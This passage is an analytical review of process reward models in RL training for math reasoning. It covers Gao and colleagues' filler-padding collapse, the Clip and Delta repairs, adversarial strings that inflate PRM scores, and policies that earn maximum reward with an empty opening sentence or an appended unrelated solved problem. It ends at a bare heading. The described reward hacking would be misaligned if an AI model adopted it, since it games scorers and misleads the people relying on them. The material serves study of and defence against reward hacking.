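The main comparison used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. The PRM started from the same model and learned from hard labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the completions for these labels. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set under greedy decoding, where the policy always writes the most likely next token, and under random sampling.

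| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success reward + ORM score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success reward + step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success reward + normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success reward + normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |

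The success-reward and ORM runs lasted five epochs (passes through the training problems), but Gao and colleagues report the step-score run after only one because its accuracy deteriorated so badly later. Normalising the step scores as in *DeepSeekMath* delayed the sharp drop in accuracy until the third epoch. Normalisation gives a negative reward to steps that score below average, but a policy can still increase its reward by repeating steps that score above average.

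The policy's solutions became longer and had many more steps. Most of the added steps were very short and did nothing to solve the problem. Late in training, some consisted of a single word or an emoji.

The ORM neither helped nor harmed training. Gao and colleagues explain this by noting that an ORM estimates whether the final answer is right, which a program can check exactly during training, so the estimate adds no information. This argument doesn't apply to search on new problems, where nobody knows the answer and an estimate is valuable.

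Training with Uesato and colleagues' ORM, by contrast, worked better than checking answers alone (68.8% against 65.0%). The ORM's score partly reflected the quality of the reasoning. Its predictions agreed with human labels of step correctness 85% of the time, but with the kind of final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. It could therefore pick out the better-reasoned solutions among several with the right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the kind of problem they used. The training method also differed, since they used their ORM to select examples to imitate, whereas Gao and colleagues added an ORM's score to a reward.

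### When filler is worth more than a right answer

Gao and colleagues print one of the padded solutions. The problem is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, and the policy's first five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Two steps near the end, "Step ready." and "Step nothing.", score 0.12 and 0.13. The return is 146.42. A right answer could contribute at most 5, and no step can score more than 1, so the solution must have over 140 steps.

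The five opening steps are themselves little more than headings, such as "Establish formula." with no formula. To see the effect of filler alone, suppose that five useful steps earned the same scores and led to the right answer. Ignoring discounting and the KL penalty, the return is

$$0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 + 0.94 + 0.93 + 5 = 9.78.$$

Now suppose the solution ends in a wrong answer but also contains 39 filler steps that score 0.13 each. The filler adds 39 × 0.13 = 5.07 points, more than the 5 points for a correct answer. This brings the return to 9.85, so training would favour the wrong solution.

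A larger success reward only raises the number of filler steps needed to overtake it. If a right answer were worth 50, that number would rise from 39 to 385. The policy can also collect both rewards, since a right solution with the same 39 filler steps would earn 14.85. At the end of any solution, another empty step adds 0.13 while stopping adds nothing, so each round of training makes stopping a little less likely.

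The KL penalty discourages this, but evidently not enough. With Gao and colleagues' coefficient of 0.1, the penalty cancels a step's reward of 0.13 once the policy makes the step about 3.7 times as likely as the reference model does. That should rule out most emoji in an otherwise normal solution. But the reference model predicts each token from the text so far, so after a long run of short, empty steps it would also assign a high probability to another. The penalty for continuing the pattern may therefore be small.

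The PRM wasn't badly wrong about the filler. It gave these steps low scores, and in reranking those scores would be enough to reject the solution:

| Aggregation rule | Five useful steps | The same steps plus 39 filler steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Product | 0.80 | almost 0 |
| Last score | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Sum | 4.78 | 9.85 |

If each solution were scored by its lowest step score, the padded solution would rank below any solution whose worst step scored above 0.13. Only summing the step scores puts it ahead, and reinforcement learning sums rewards by default. *Math-Shepherd* used the minimum for reranking but gave a reward at every step in training.

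Repeating a correct step is another kind of filler that the minimum also fails to penalize. If the policy repeats a step that scores 0.96, six copies add up to 5.76, again more than the reward for a right answer, while the minimum stays at 0.93. In reranking, the repetition would make no difference. An empty heading that scores 0.93 is a more serious problem, because the scorer gives a high score to a step with no content, whether the scores are summed or the minimum is taken.

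### Padding and collapse in other experiments

Gao and colleagues' PRM was small and trained on automatic labels, so a better scorer might have avoided the collapse. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. It was among the best open scorers of its time at finding the first error in a solution. When they used the sum of its step scores as a training reward, training still collapsed at step 25, whether or not they also used verifiable rewards. By step 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

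The policy trained on summed step scores learned to describe how it would approach the problem without solving it. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the sum, because the range of possible returns grows with the number of steps. They replaced the sum with credit based on the minimum step score.

Dividing the sum by the number of steps sets an upper limit on the reward but doesn't remove the incentive to pad, because easy steps raise the average. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, their average is 0.8, and adding three trivial steps that each score 1 raises it to 0.9. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training with a reward that was 40% average step score and 60% a verdict on the whole solution. The number of steps rose steadily during training. The policy used 19 steps on one problem early on and 39 later, because it had begun to spread simple additions over several steps.

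Agents that use tools can show similar behaviour. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that when a video-editing agent was trained with step rewards at a fixed weight, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined after the 30th update. In tests, 44.1% of this agent's attempts were truncated, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on outcomes alone.

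The step reward doesn't have to come from a learned scorer. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a slide-making agent that received a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. During training it collapsed into calling a single tool, a review function that reports success whatever the state of the slides. The bonus was one cause, and the lack of a KL penalty was another.

Step rewards can also do harm when longer solutions earn no extra reward. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, rewarded parts of a solution according to how much they raised the estimated chance of success, and centred these rewards within each solution so that extra text couldn't raise the total. At low weights, the trained models were about as accurate as models trained on outcomes alone, but at a high weight they were 12.4 points less accurate. Although solutions stayed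 the same length, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Capping the return is therefore not enough to prevent harm.

*Math-Shepherd*'s training succeeded with a reward at every step, and two settings may have helped. Sequences could be no longer than 512 tokens, which limited the room for filler. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 0.0000001 for Mistral, a tenth of the rate Gao and colleagues used for their 1.5-billion-parameter models. Shorter solutions and smaller updates both reduce optimisation pressure, but no one has tested this explanation by changing the settings one at a time. A stronger KL penalty is unlikely to be the reason, because *Math-Shepherd*'s coefficient was 0.04, lower than Gao and colleagues' 0.1.

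### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues first looked at two simple corrections for length. One divides each step score by the number of steps, and the other subtracts a penalty for each step. They padded a correct solution and calculated the returns. With the penalty, the solution still got a higher return when they added nonsense steps at the end or repeated a middle step. Repeating the last sentence often enough raised the return under both corrections.

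They then designed two rules that put an upper limit on what a policy can earn from step scores. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{Clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With an illustrative threshold of 0.9, all five useful steps in the earlier example earn 0, and each filler step lowers the return by 0.77. The policy can no longer raise its return by adding or repeating correct steps, only by avoiding bad ones.

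Delta replaces each score with the difference between that score and the next one:

$$r_k^{\text{Delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because the success reward already covers it. When the program adds up the rewards from step $k$ onwards, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first survives:

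$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \cdots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k.$$

The return at step $k$ is therefore $\alpha r_k + \mathrm{Correct}(q, s)$, however many steps follow. Since a score can't exceed 1, the return is at most $\alpha + 1$.

Delta also changes credit assignment. In the class-average example from the first section, the wrong second step had a return of 1.90 under the plain sum, mostly from later steps. Under Delta, its return from step scores is only its own score, 0.10. Each step is therefore credited only with its own score and the final result. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, so a step's reward rises when the next step is worse, but this bonus cancels out when later rewards are added to the return. Progress rewards, one of the later repairs, subtract in the opposite order.

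Gao and colleagues also combined the rules by clipping the scores and then taking differences. The table shows the return at the first step of the filler example under each version, with a threshold of 0.9 and 5 points for a right answer.

| Solution | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five useful steps, right answer | 9.78 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 5.00 |
| With 39 filler steps, wrong answer | 9.85 | −30.03 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
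| With 39 filler steps, right answer | 14.85 | −25.03 | 5.98 | 5.00 |

All three versions rank the short right solution above the padded wrong one. Clip alone has the side effect of ranking a padded right solution far below an unpadded wrong one. Delta leaves the total unchanged when the policy adds filler, but each filler step still has a lower return than a useful step would in its place.

Neither rule can correct the scores. If an empty heading scores 0.95, both rules count it as a real step, and only the success reward can discourage it.

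### How much the repaired scores added

The repairs kept training stable for all five epochs. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, greedy accuracy was 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, compared with 30.58% with the success reward alone. Using both therefore added 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. The model trained with both scored 6.54 points higher than the untrained model, and the one trained with the success reward alone scored 5.68 points higher.

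A difference of that size could be due to chance. With 5,000 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.65 points from the choice of problems alone, and two training runs with the same reward would also differ somewhat. Results for five more Qwen models provide a better test.

| Model | Greedy, success reward | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampled, success reward | Sampled, with Clip and Delta |
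| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58% | 31.44% | 27.05% | 28.20% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26% | 70.94% | 66.29% | 68.13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34% | 76.78% | 74.22% | 74.63% |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14% | 60.54% | 56.39% | 58.17% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42% | 76.00% | 73.12% | 74.09% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16% | 83.38% | 79.95% | 81.22% |

Greedy accuracy improved for five of the six models, by an average of 0.36 points across all six. Sampled accuracy improved for every model, by an average of 1.24 points. This consistency suggests a real but small benefit. The gain was larger for sampled answers, so the step scores may mainly have helped the policy produce good solutions more reliably. The share of problems that Qwen2-1.5B solved at least once in 16 attempts was 61.70% with or without the step scores.

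The comparison also leaves out the work of labelling steps, training the PRM and running it on every solution, none of which is needed when checking only the final answer.

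## Which scorer errors does training find that reranking can miss?

Even when adding steps no longer raises the reward, a policy can still learn to write steps that read well but score higher than they deserve. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open PRMs for such errors. With one of them as the only reward, a small policy reached the maximum score of 1.0 by writing a single sentence saying it would solve the problem.

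Fluent text, which reads like a competent solution, usually comes with valid reasoning, in which each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. A PRM that partly judges fluency can therefore do well on ordinary solutions. Its errors matter once something starts to produce fluent text without valid reasoning.

### How accepted errors affect each use

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested several PRMs on PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in individual steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open PRM, accepted 95% of the correct steps but rejected only 31% of the wrong ones. They attribute part of this to unbalanced training data, since 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct. GenPRM-7B erred more in the other direction, rejecting 74% of wrong steps but accepting only 52% of correct ones.

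Accepting wrong solutions limits best-of-n. Suppose a scorer only accepts or rejects whole solutions, and the program picks at random among the accepted ones. If a share $p$ of samples is right, and the scorer accepts every right solution and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, the chance of picking a right solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

as the number of samples grows. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$ that is 77%, however many samples the program draws. Wrongly rejecting 30% of right solutions would do less harm, because with enough samples some right solution would still get through.

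The same kind of error can spread in training. Agrawal and colleagues use the standard result that the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the original probability of each text by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the text's reward. Suppose a policy writes a certain empty answer once in 10,000 samples, and the PRM gives it 1.0 and everything else 0.5. Best-of-16 would encounter that answer on about 0.16% of problems. The ideal policy would write it 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.04$, but only 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, so a strong penalty helps. A training run can reinforce the empty answer only after sampling it, but a run that samples 4,000 solutions per update would sample it about once every two or three updates.

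### Edited solutions

Tiwari and colleagues first measured how much edits to a solution or its problem change the score. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit to examples from ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions in which human experts had marked the first error. Four kinds change only the style, and the other four break the link between the problem and the reasoning or put an unfounded assumption into a step. They scored each solution by its last step for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which estimates the chance of success, and by its lowest step score for the Qwen PRM, which looks for the first error. The table shows the average change in score.

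| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style edits moved nearly all scores by less than 0.1. The scorers caught broken logic inconsistently. The Qwen PRM took a full point off many solutions with an inserted assumption, but almost nothing off many others. The paper contradicts itself on swapped problems. Its text describes a typical drop of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, but the averages in its summary table show a larger drop for Qwen. It is therefore unclear which PRM handles this edit better, though both accounts show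 scorers accepting solutions to the wrong problem.

The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 when someone changed the numbers in the problem, even though the solution read just as fluently. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. Some of the small drops in score may also be reasonable. One edit printed in the paper adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step and then continues as before, which need not invalidate the rest.

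Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found larger effects of style. They had a language model lengthen steps without changing their meaning, and PRMs scored the longer versions higher. This error does show up in reranking. When they corrected the Qwen PRM's scores for length, its best-of-16 accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45.0% to 49.0%, and the chosen solutions became 44% shorter.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) changed the structure of 4,687 solutions without changing their final answers. Inserting redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions, and reordering steps raised Skywork's score by more than 10% in 30.2%. These results don't directly contradict the small changes in the table. The 10% is relative, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts. Tiwari and colleagues also changed the wording inside steps instead of adding or moving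 whole steps, and for Qwen they used the minimum step score, which extra steps can't raise directly.

### Searching for text that scores too highly

Edits chosen in advance can reveal only the errors that their designer thought of. Tiwari and colleagues next used an optimiser with access to the PRM's internal calculations to find strings of up to 100 tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They ran the optimiser on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then tried the resulting strings on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

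| PRM | Average score without the string | With a 100-token string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork PRM was highly vulnerable and the larger one much less so. The Qwen PRM appeared to resist the attack completely. Eight test solutions are too few for precise estimates, although a rise of 0.62 is unlikely to be due to chance. The Qwen result is weaker evidence, because the search may have failed to find a string that works. Even on the solutions used for optimisation, the best 100-token string scored 0.437, compared with 0.658 for no string.

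The paper attributes Qwen's resistance to the minimum, arguing that optimising one step's score pushes other steps' scores down. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested the effect of the minimum more directly. They edited correct solutions to GSM8K problems to make the final answers wrong, and counted an exploit whenever the PRM's score rose. The edits came in five types and five strengths. For each of the 25 combinations, the search kept the most successful edit and used it as a starting point for new ones. This method, quality-diversity search, aims to find varied failures rather than many versions of the worst one.

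The search tried 45 edits on each of 107 solutions. Averaging the Qwen PRM's step scores gave 44 exploits, with a largest gain of 0.294, while taking the minimum gave one. In a control experiment, harmless filler raised the average but edits that only corrupted the mathematics never did, so the exploits didn't depend on persuasive language. On the harder problems of MATH-500, taking the minimum made exploits much less severe but didn't eliminate them. It gave 19 exploits with a largest gain of 0.020, compared with 41 and 0.232 for the average.

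Counting exploits can mislead because some barely change the score. A second PRM, from the RLHFlow project, had hundreds of exploits, but none raised its score by more than 0.005. For Qwen with averaging, the search found an exploit on 15% of problems if the score had to rise by at least 0.01, and on 3.7% if it had to rise by at least 0.1.

Shihab and Afrin also ran a small ranking test that shows how reranking can miss such errors. For each of 54 problems, the Qwen PRM had to rank a correct solution above three corrupted versions of it. Using the average step score, it succeeded every time. Yet a search that adapted to the scores found exploits for eight of the same problems, with a largest gain of 0.333. After the team fine-tuned the PRM on exploits from other problems, two to four of the 54 remained vulnerable, and the largest remaining gain was about two-thirds of the original. Fine-tuning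 on random edits worked at least as well, so the benefit came from training on exploits rather than from this particular search.

### Training on PRM scores alone

Both searches change or add to an existing solution, but a policy in training can abandon the solution altogether. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward.

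With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for the first error has nothing to penalise. Taking the minimum step score had worked well against filler, but it doesn't help when the only step contains no error and does nothing to solve the problem.

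This failure is somewhere between a scoring error and a badly chosen target. The sentence is arguably correct, as the Qwen PRM scored it, though Lightman and colleagues' annotators would probably have marked it neutral. But it makes no progress, and a reward for correctness alone does not encourage the policy to make any. The same weakness would rarely matter in reranking, because a fixed policy almost never stops after its opening line, and a program can discard any output without a final answer.

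*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collapse, in which a policy learned to write only opening phrases such as "Thought process:", even though the judge, a general-purpose language model, was given the reference answer.

The 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM failed differently. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were almost all wrong. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the team had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. If the reward had risen because the reasoning improved, the rephrased solutions should still score highly.

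| Solutions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, original wording | 0.641 |

Training had raised the average score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The paper attributes this 43% to style and the other 57% to content. "Content" may be a misleading label, because accuracy on the training problems hardly improved. The part that survived rephrasing could include a solution's length, its layout or the methods it claims to use, all of which can raise the score even when the solution is wrong.

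Rephrasing lowered the scores of these solutions by far more than the 0.02 average drop in the editing test. One possible reason is that training had selected wording that suits the scorer, which ordinary solutions don't have. But the training run also used the smaller Skywork PRM, which may be more sensitive to style than the 7-billion-parameter one used in the editing test.

### Was the policy too weak?

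The AIME problems were almost impossible for a policy of this size. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so when all of them are wrong, the PRM can only reward some wrong solutions more than others. Even a fairly accurate PRM might have misdirected the policy's training under these conditions. The runs show that PRM scores can rise without progress, but not what happens when the policy often writes correct solutions.

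*ScalePRM* provides that test. Its policy had 7 billion parameters, already solved 79.0% of MATH-500, and trained on 17,000 problems. Its PRMs were more accurate than GPT-4o at finding errors on ProcessBench. Training still failed, with the reward reaching 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy fell to almost zero. The policy had learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem with a correct solution, which the PRM judged instead. Adding up step scores couldn't be the cause, because the reward was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution.

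The team closed this loophole with format rules that gave no reward to outputs with more than one final answer or with any text after it. With these rules, training with a PRM that wrote out its reasons before judging each step produced a policy that averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on verifiable rewards. The PRM was a useful reward once the policy could no longer change which problem the PRM scored. The rules would have made little difference in reranking, since a fixed policy rarely appends a second problem.

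A stronger policy may exploit a scorer's faults sooner. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared two versions of a PRM, one trained with standard supervision and one without supervision. With the supervised version as the reward, training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The unsupervised version caused no visible hacking with either policy. With a third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, both versions led to hacking, though of different kinds. A successful run with one policy therefore doesn't show that a scorer is safe with another.

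The same pattern appeared outside mathematics. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), researchers trained a PRM on 10,000 attempts by an agent. As the agent trained against it, the PRM's reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Tiwari and colleagues propose combining PRMs with different weaknesses, but this result suggests that training them on different examples would not be enough.

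Training with a PRM that accepts fewer wrong steps has given better results on some benchmarks but not others. Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen PRM to rank correct steps above plausible wrong ones, which lowered the share of wrong steps it accepted from 69% to 47% but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each version. The policy trained with the new PRM scored higher on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%), AMC and MATH-500, but slightly lower on two other benchmarks. Both policies scored 0% on AIME. These results don't show whether either PRM improved the policy, because they don't include the untrained policy's scores.

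### Would a verifiable reward have prevented it?

Tiwari and colleagues didn't reward their policies for correct answers. With a single point for correctness, a correct solution with equally good steps would have earned more than the empty opening sentence, but the point wouldn't have helped on problems that the policy never solved. Summed step rewards can also outweigh the correctness reward, as they did in Gao and colleagues' runs.

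In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens in existing data. They used about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Each step had a label of +1 or −1. They added up each solution's labels, plus one point if its answer was right, and checked which solutions had the highest total for their question.

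| | Highest total for its question | Lower total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 7.4% | 44.8% |
| Wrong answer | 3.2% | 44.6% |

About three in ten of the top-scoring solutions were wrong (3.2 out of 10.6). A wrong solution can score higher than a correct one if it has many good steps. For example, a solution with twelve good steps and one bad one totals 11, while a correct solution with five good steps totals 6. The study concludes that these rewards encourage long, plausible reasoning that ends in the wrong answer.

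Part of that incentive comes from adding up the labels rather than from errors in them. Many of the correct solutions with lower totals may also have been outscored only by longer correct ones. And if the data has no correct solution to a question, a wrong one can get the highest total without outscoring a correct one. The wrong top scorers therefore indicate a risk, but they don't measure how often a trained policy would exploit it.

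One of the study's remedies subtracts a solution's average step reward from each of its step rewards. The adjusted rewards add up to zero, so the total depends only on the final answer. In the data, wrong solutions no longer had the highest total and right solutions no longer had a lower one, as the arithmetic guarantees. But individual steps still receive different rewards, and the study did not train a policy to test whether those rewards would lead it to repeat the wrong steps.

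## What have developers of reasoning models reported?

Most of the failures described so far involved policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The companies that train much larger reasoning models have commented on PRMs, usually in a paragraph or less. The fullest account is in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025), which describes a model with 671 billion parameters.

### How DeepSeek rewarded reasoning

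DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using GRPO and no worked solutions. A program gave each solution two equally weighted rewards: a verifiable reward for accuracy and a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The team used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, either for steps or for whole answers, because they had observed that such models are susceptible to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process.

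This training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. Each update used 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, so the program scored about 5.3 million solutions. In *ScalePRM*'s failed run, the policy reached the maximum reward after only 50 to 100 training steps, with almost no correct answers. A PRM in DeepSeek's run would have had to remain reliable for at least 100 times as many steps.

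The KL penalty would have given little protection. DeepSeek set the coefficient to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *Math-Shepherd*. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, so the penalty no longer pulled the policy back towards its starting point.

The team did use learned rewards in the last stage of training the final model, DeepSeek-R1. Two reward models scored answers to general requests, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a plot of a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The team had tried to prevent one likely cause of hacking by training the helpfulness model on preferred and rejected answers of similar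 length.

That plot is the paper's only direct evidence of reward hacking, and it involves a scorer that rated whole answers rather than steps. Limited use of learned reward seems to have helped. During the last stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME and MATH-500 accuracy each rose by less than 2 points.

### DeepSeek's objections to PRMs

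An appendix on unsuccessful attempts gives three reasons why PRMs may not succeed in practice. The first is that steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Suppose a model working on the class-average problem writes: "The total is 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100. Wait, two students scored 100, so it's 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 200." Splitting the text into sentences produces a wrong step followed by a right one, while splitting it into paragraphs produces a single step that ends correctly. Such passages probably became more common during training, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to seven-fold.

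The second objection is that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling is too slow to scale up. Predicting eventual success instead of correctness is also hard. In explaining why they chose GRPO over PPO, the team point out that a value network has to predict the final reward from a partial solution, which is difficult if the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. A PRM that estimates value has to make the same prediction.

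The third objection is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training. "Inevitably" is too strong. The 2022 study cited for it, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is about reward models that score whole answers, and *ScalePRM*'s policy outperformed one trained on verifiable rewards once format rules had closed the loophole.

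In the appendix, DeepSeek acknowledges that PRMs show "a good ability to rerank the top-N responses" and can assist guided search. It concludes that in its experiments these advantages were limited compared with the extra computation that a PRM added to large-scale reinforcement learning. This judgement is about computation, and it could hold even for a PRM that no policy had hacked. DeepSeek also warns that its failures don't mean such approaches are "incapable of developing effective reasoning models".

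The core contributors to *DeepSeek-R1* include Peiyi Wang, lead author of *Math-Shepherd*, and Zhihong Shao, lead author of *DeepSeekMath*. Both earlier papers reported better results from step scores than from outcome scores, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the failure.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek also tried to improve its model with Monte Carlo tree search. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided the search for answers to a set of problems. The team then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. In principle, a better value model leads to better searches, which provide better training data for both models.

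The first difficulty was the size of the search space. A language model can continue a sentence in far more ways than the few dozen legal moves a chess player chooses from. Even with three plausible choices for each token, a 100-token step could take about 5 × 10⁴⁷ forms. The team therefore limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, which sometimes left the model stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. For example, if the policy writes the one useful next step 10% of the time and the search tries only four continuations, the search misses that step about 66% of the time.

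The other difficulty was the value model, which guides every step of the search. It is hard to train one that can judge individual steps, so the cycle of improvement didn't start. The team still think that tree search can improve answers when a trained value model guides a fixed policy. As with PRMs, the scorer was more useful for search than for training, but the team don't attribute the tree-search failure to reward hacking.

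### Kimi k1.5 and the value of wrong steps

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, slightly higher than OpenAI's o1. The team trained it without PRMs, value functions or Monte Carlo tree search. They reasoned that a model with room for a long answer can search within its own text by trying a step, judging it and going back if necessary, so a longer answer allows more search. They trained with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy kept improving as the context grew.

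The Kimi team also hypothesize that even a perfect value function might be unsuitable for training such a model. Suppose the policy chooses between a correct next step and a wrong one with equal probability, then reaches the right answer 90% of the time after the correct step and 30% of the time after the wrong one. The value before the choice is 0.6, so a perfect value function gives the wrong step an advantage of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, even in a solution that later recovers. The team argue that this discourages useful exploration. If only the final answer earns a reward, a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets positive credit throughout, and the policy can learn from trial and error.

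This argument leaves out the solutions that make the mistake and never recover. Kimi's training method compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If that average is 0.6, the wrong step gets the following credit:

| After the wrong step | How often | Credit from the final answer | Credit from a perfect value function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy recovers | 30% | +0.4 | −0.3 |
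| The policy doesn't recover | 70% | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average | | −0.3 | −0.3 |

On average, a final-answer reward discourages the wrong step as much as a perfect value function does, but its credit varies more between samples. A perfect value function would also give the recovery more credit, an advantage of 0.7 rather than 0.4, because the recovery raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 1. It would therefore train the policy to correct mistakes without rewarding it for making them.

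The argument works better against PRMs that score correctness. If the policy recovered well enough to succeed 90% of the time after either step, a final-answer reward and a perfect value function would both stop discouraging the wrong step, but a correctness PRM would still give it a low score. Practice at recovering might also help on harder problems later, which is the team's main concern, but a final-answer reward doesn't measure this either.

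Kimi's reward for mathematics came from a learned model. The same answer can be written in several forms, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2), so the team trained a model to compare each response with the reference answer. In training, they used a version that reasoned before giving its verdict, which was right in 98.5% of spot checks, compared with 84.4% for a version that only output a score. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes language models that check answers against a reference as robust against reward hacking. But this protection can fail, and Zhao and colleagues' policy earned rewards from such a judge by writing only opening phrases.

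### Qwen and OpenAI

Alibaba's Qwen team announced a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters in *QwQ-32B* (March 2025). For mathematics and code, Qwen rewarded outcomes, using a program that checked final answers and a server that ran the code "rather than relying on traditional reward models". The model got no partial credit for intermediate steps, according to the newsletter article *Compact Reasoning*. A second phase of training, aimed at general abilities, used learned reward models alongside rule-based checks, according to VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open-source model QwQ-32B matches DeepSeek-R1 with way smaller compute requirements*. Qwen had a suitable scorer, since it had already released the PRM used in several of the experiments in earlier sections, but it didn't attribute its choice of rewards to hacking in the announcement.

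OpenAI created PRM800K, but it released o1 in September 2024 without disclosing what rewards it had used to train the model.

### Two smaller reports

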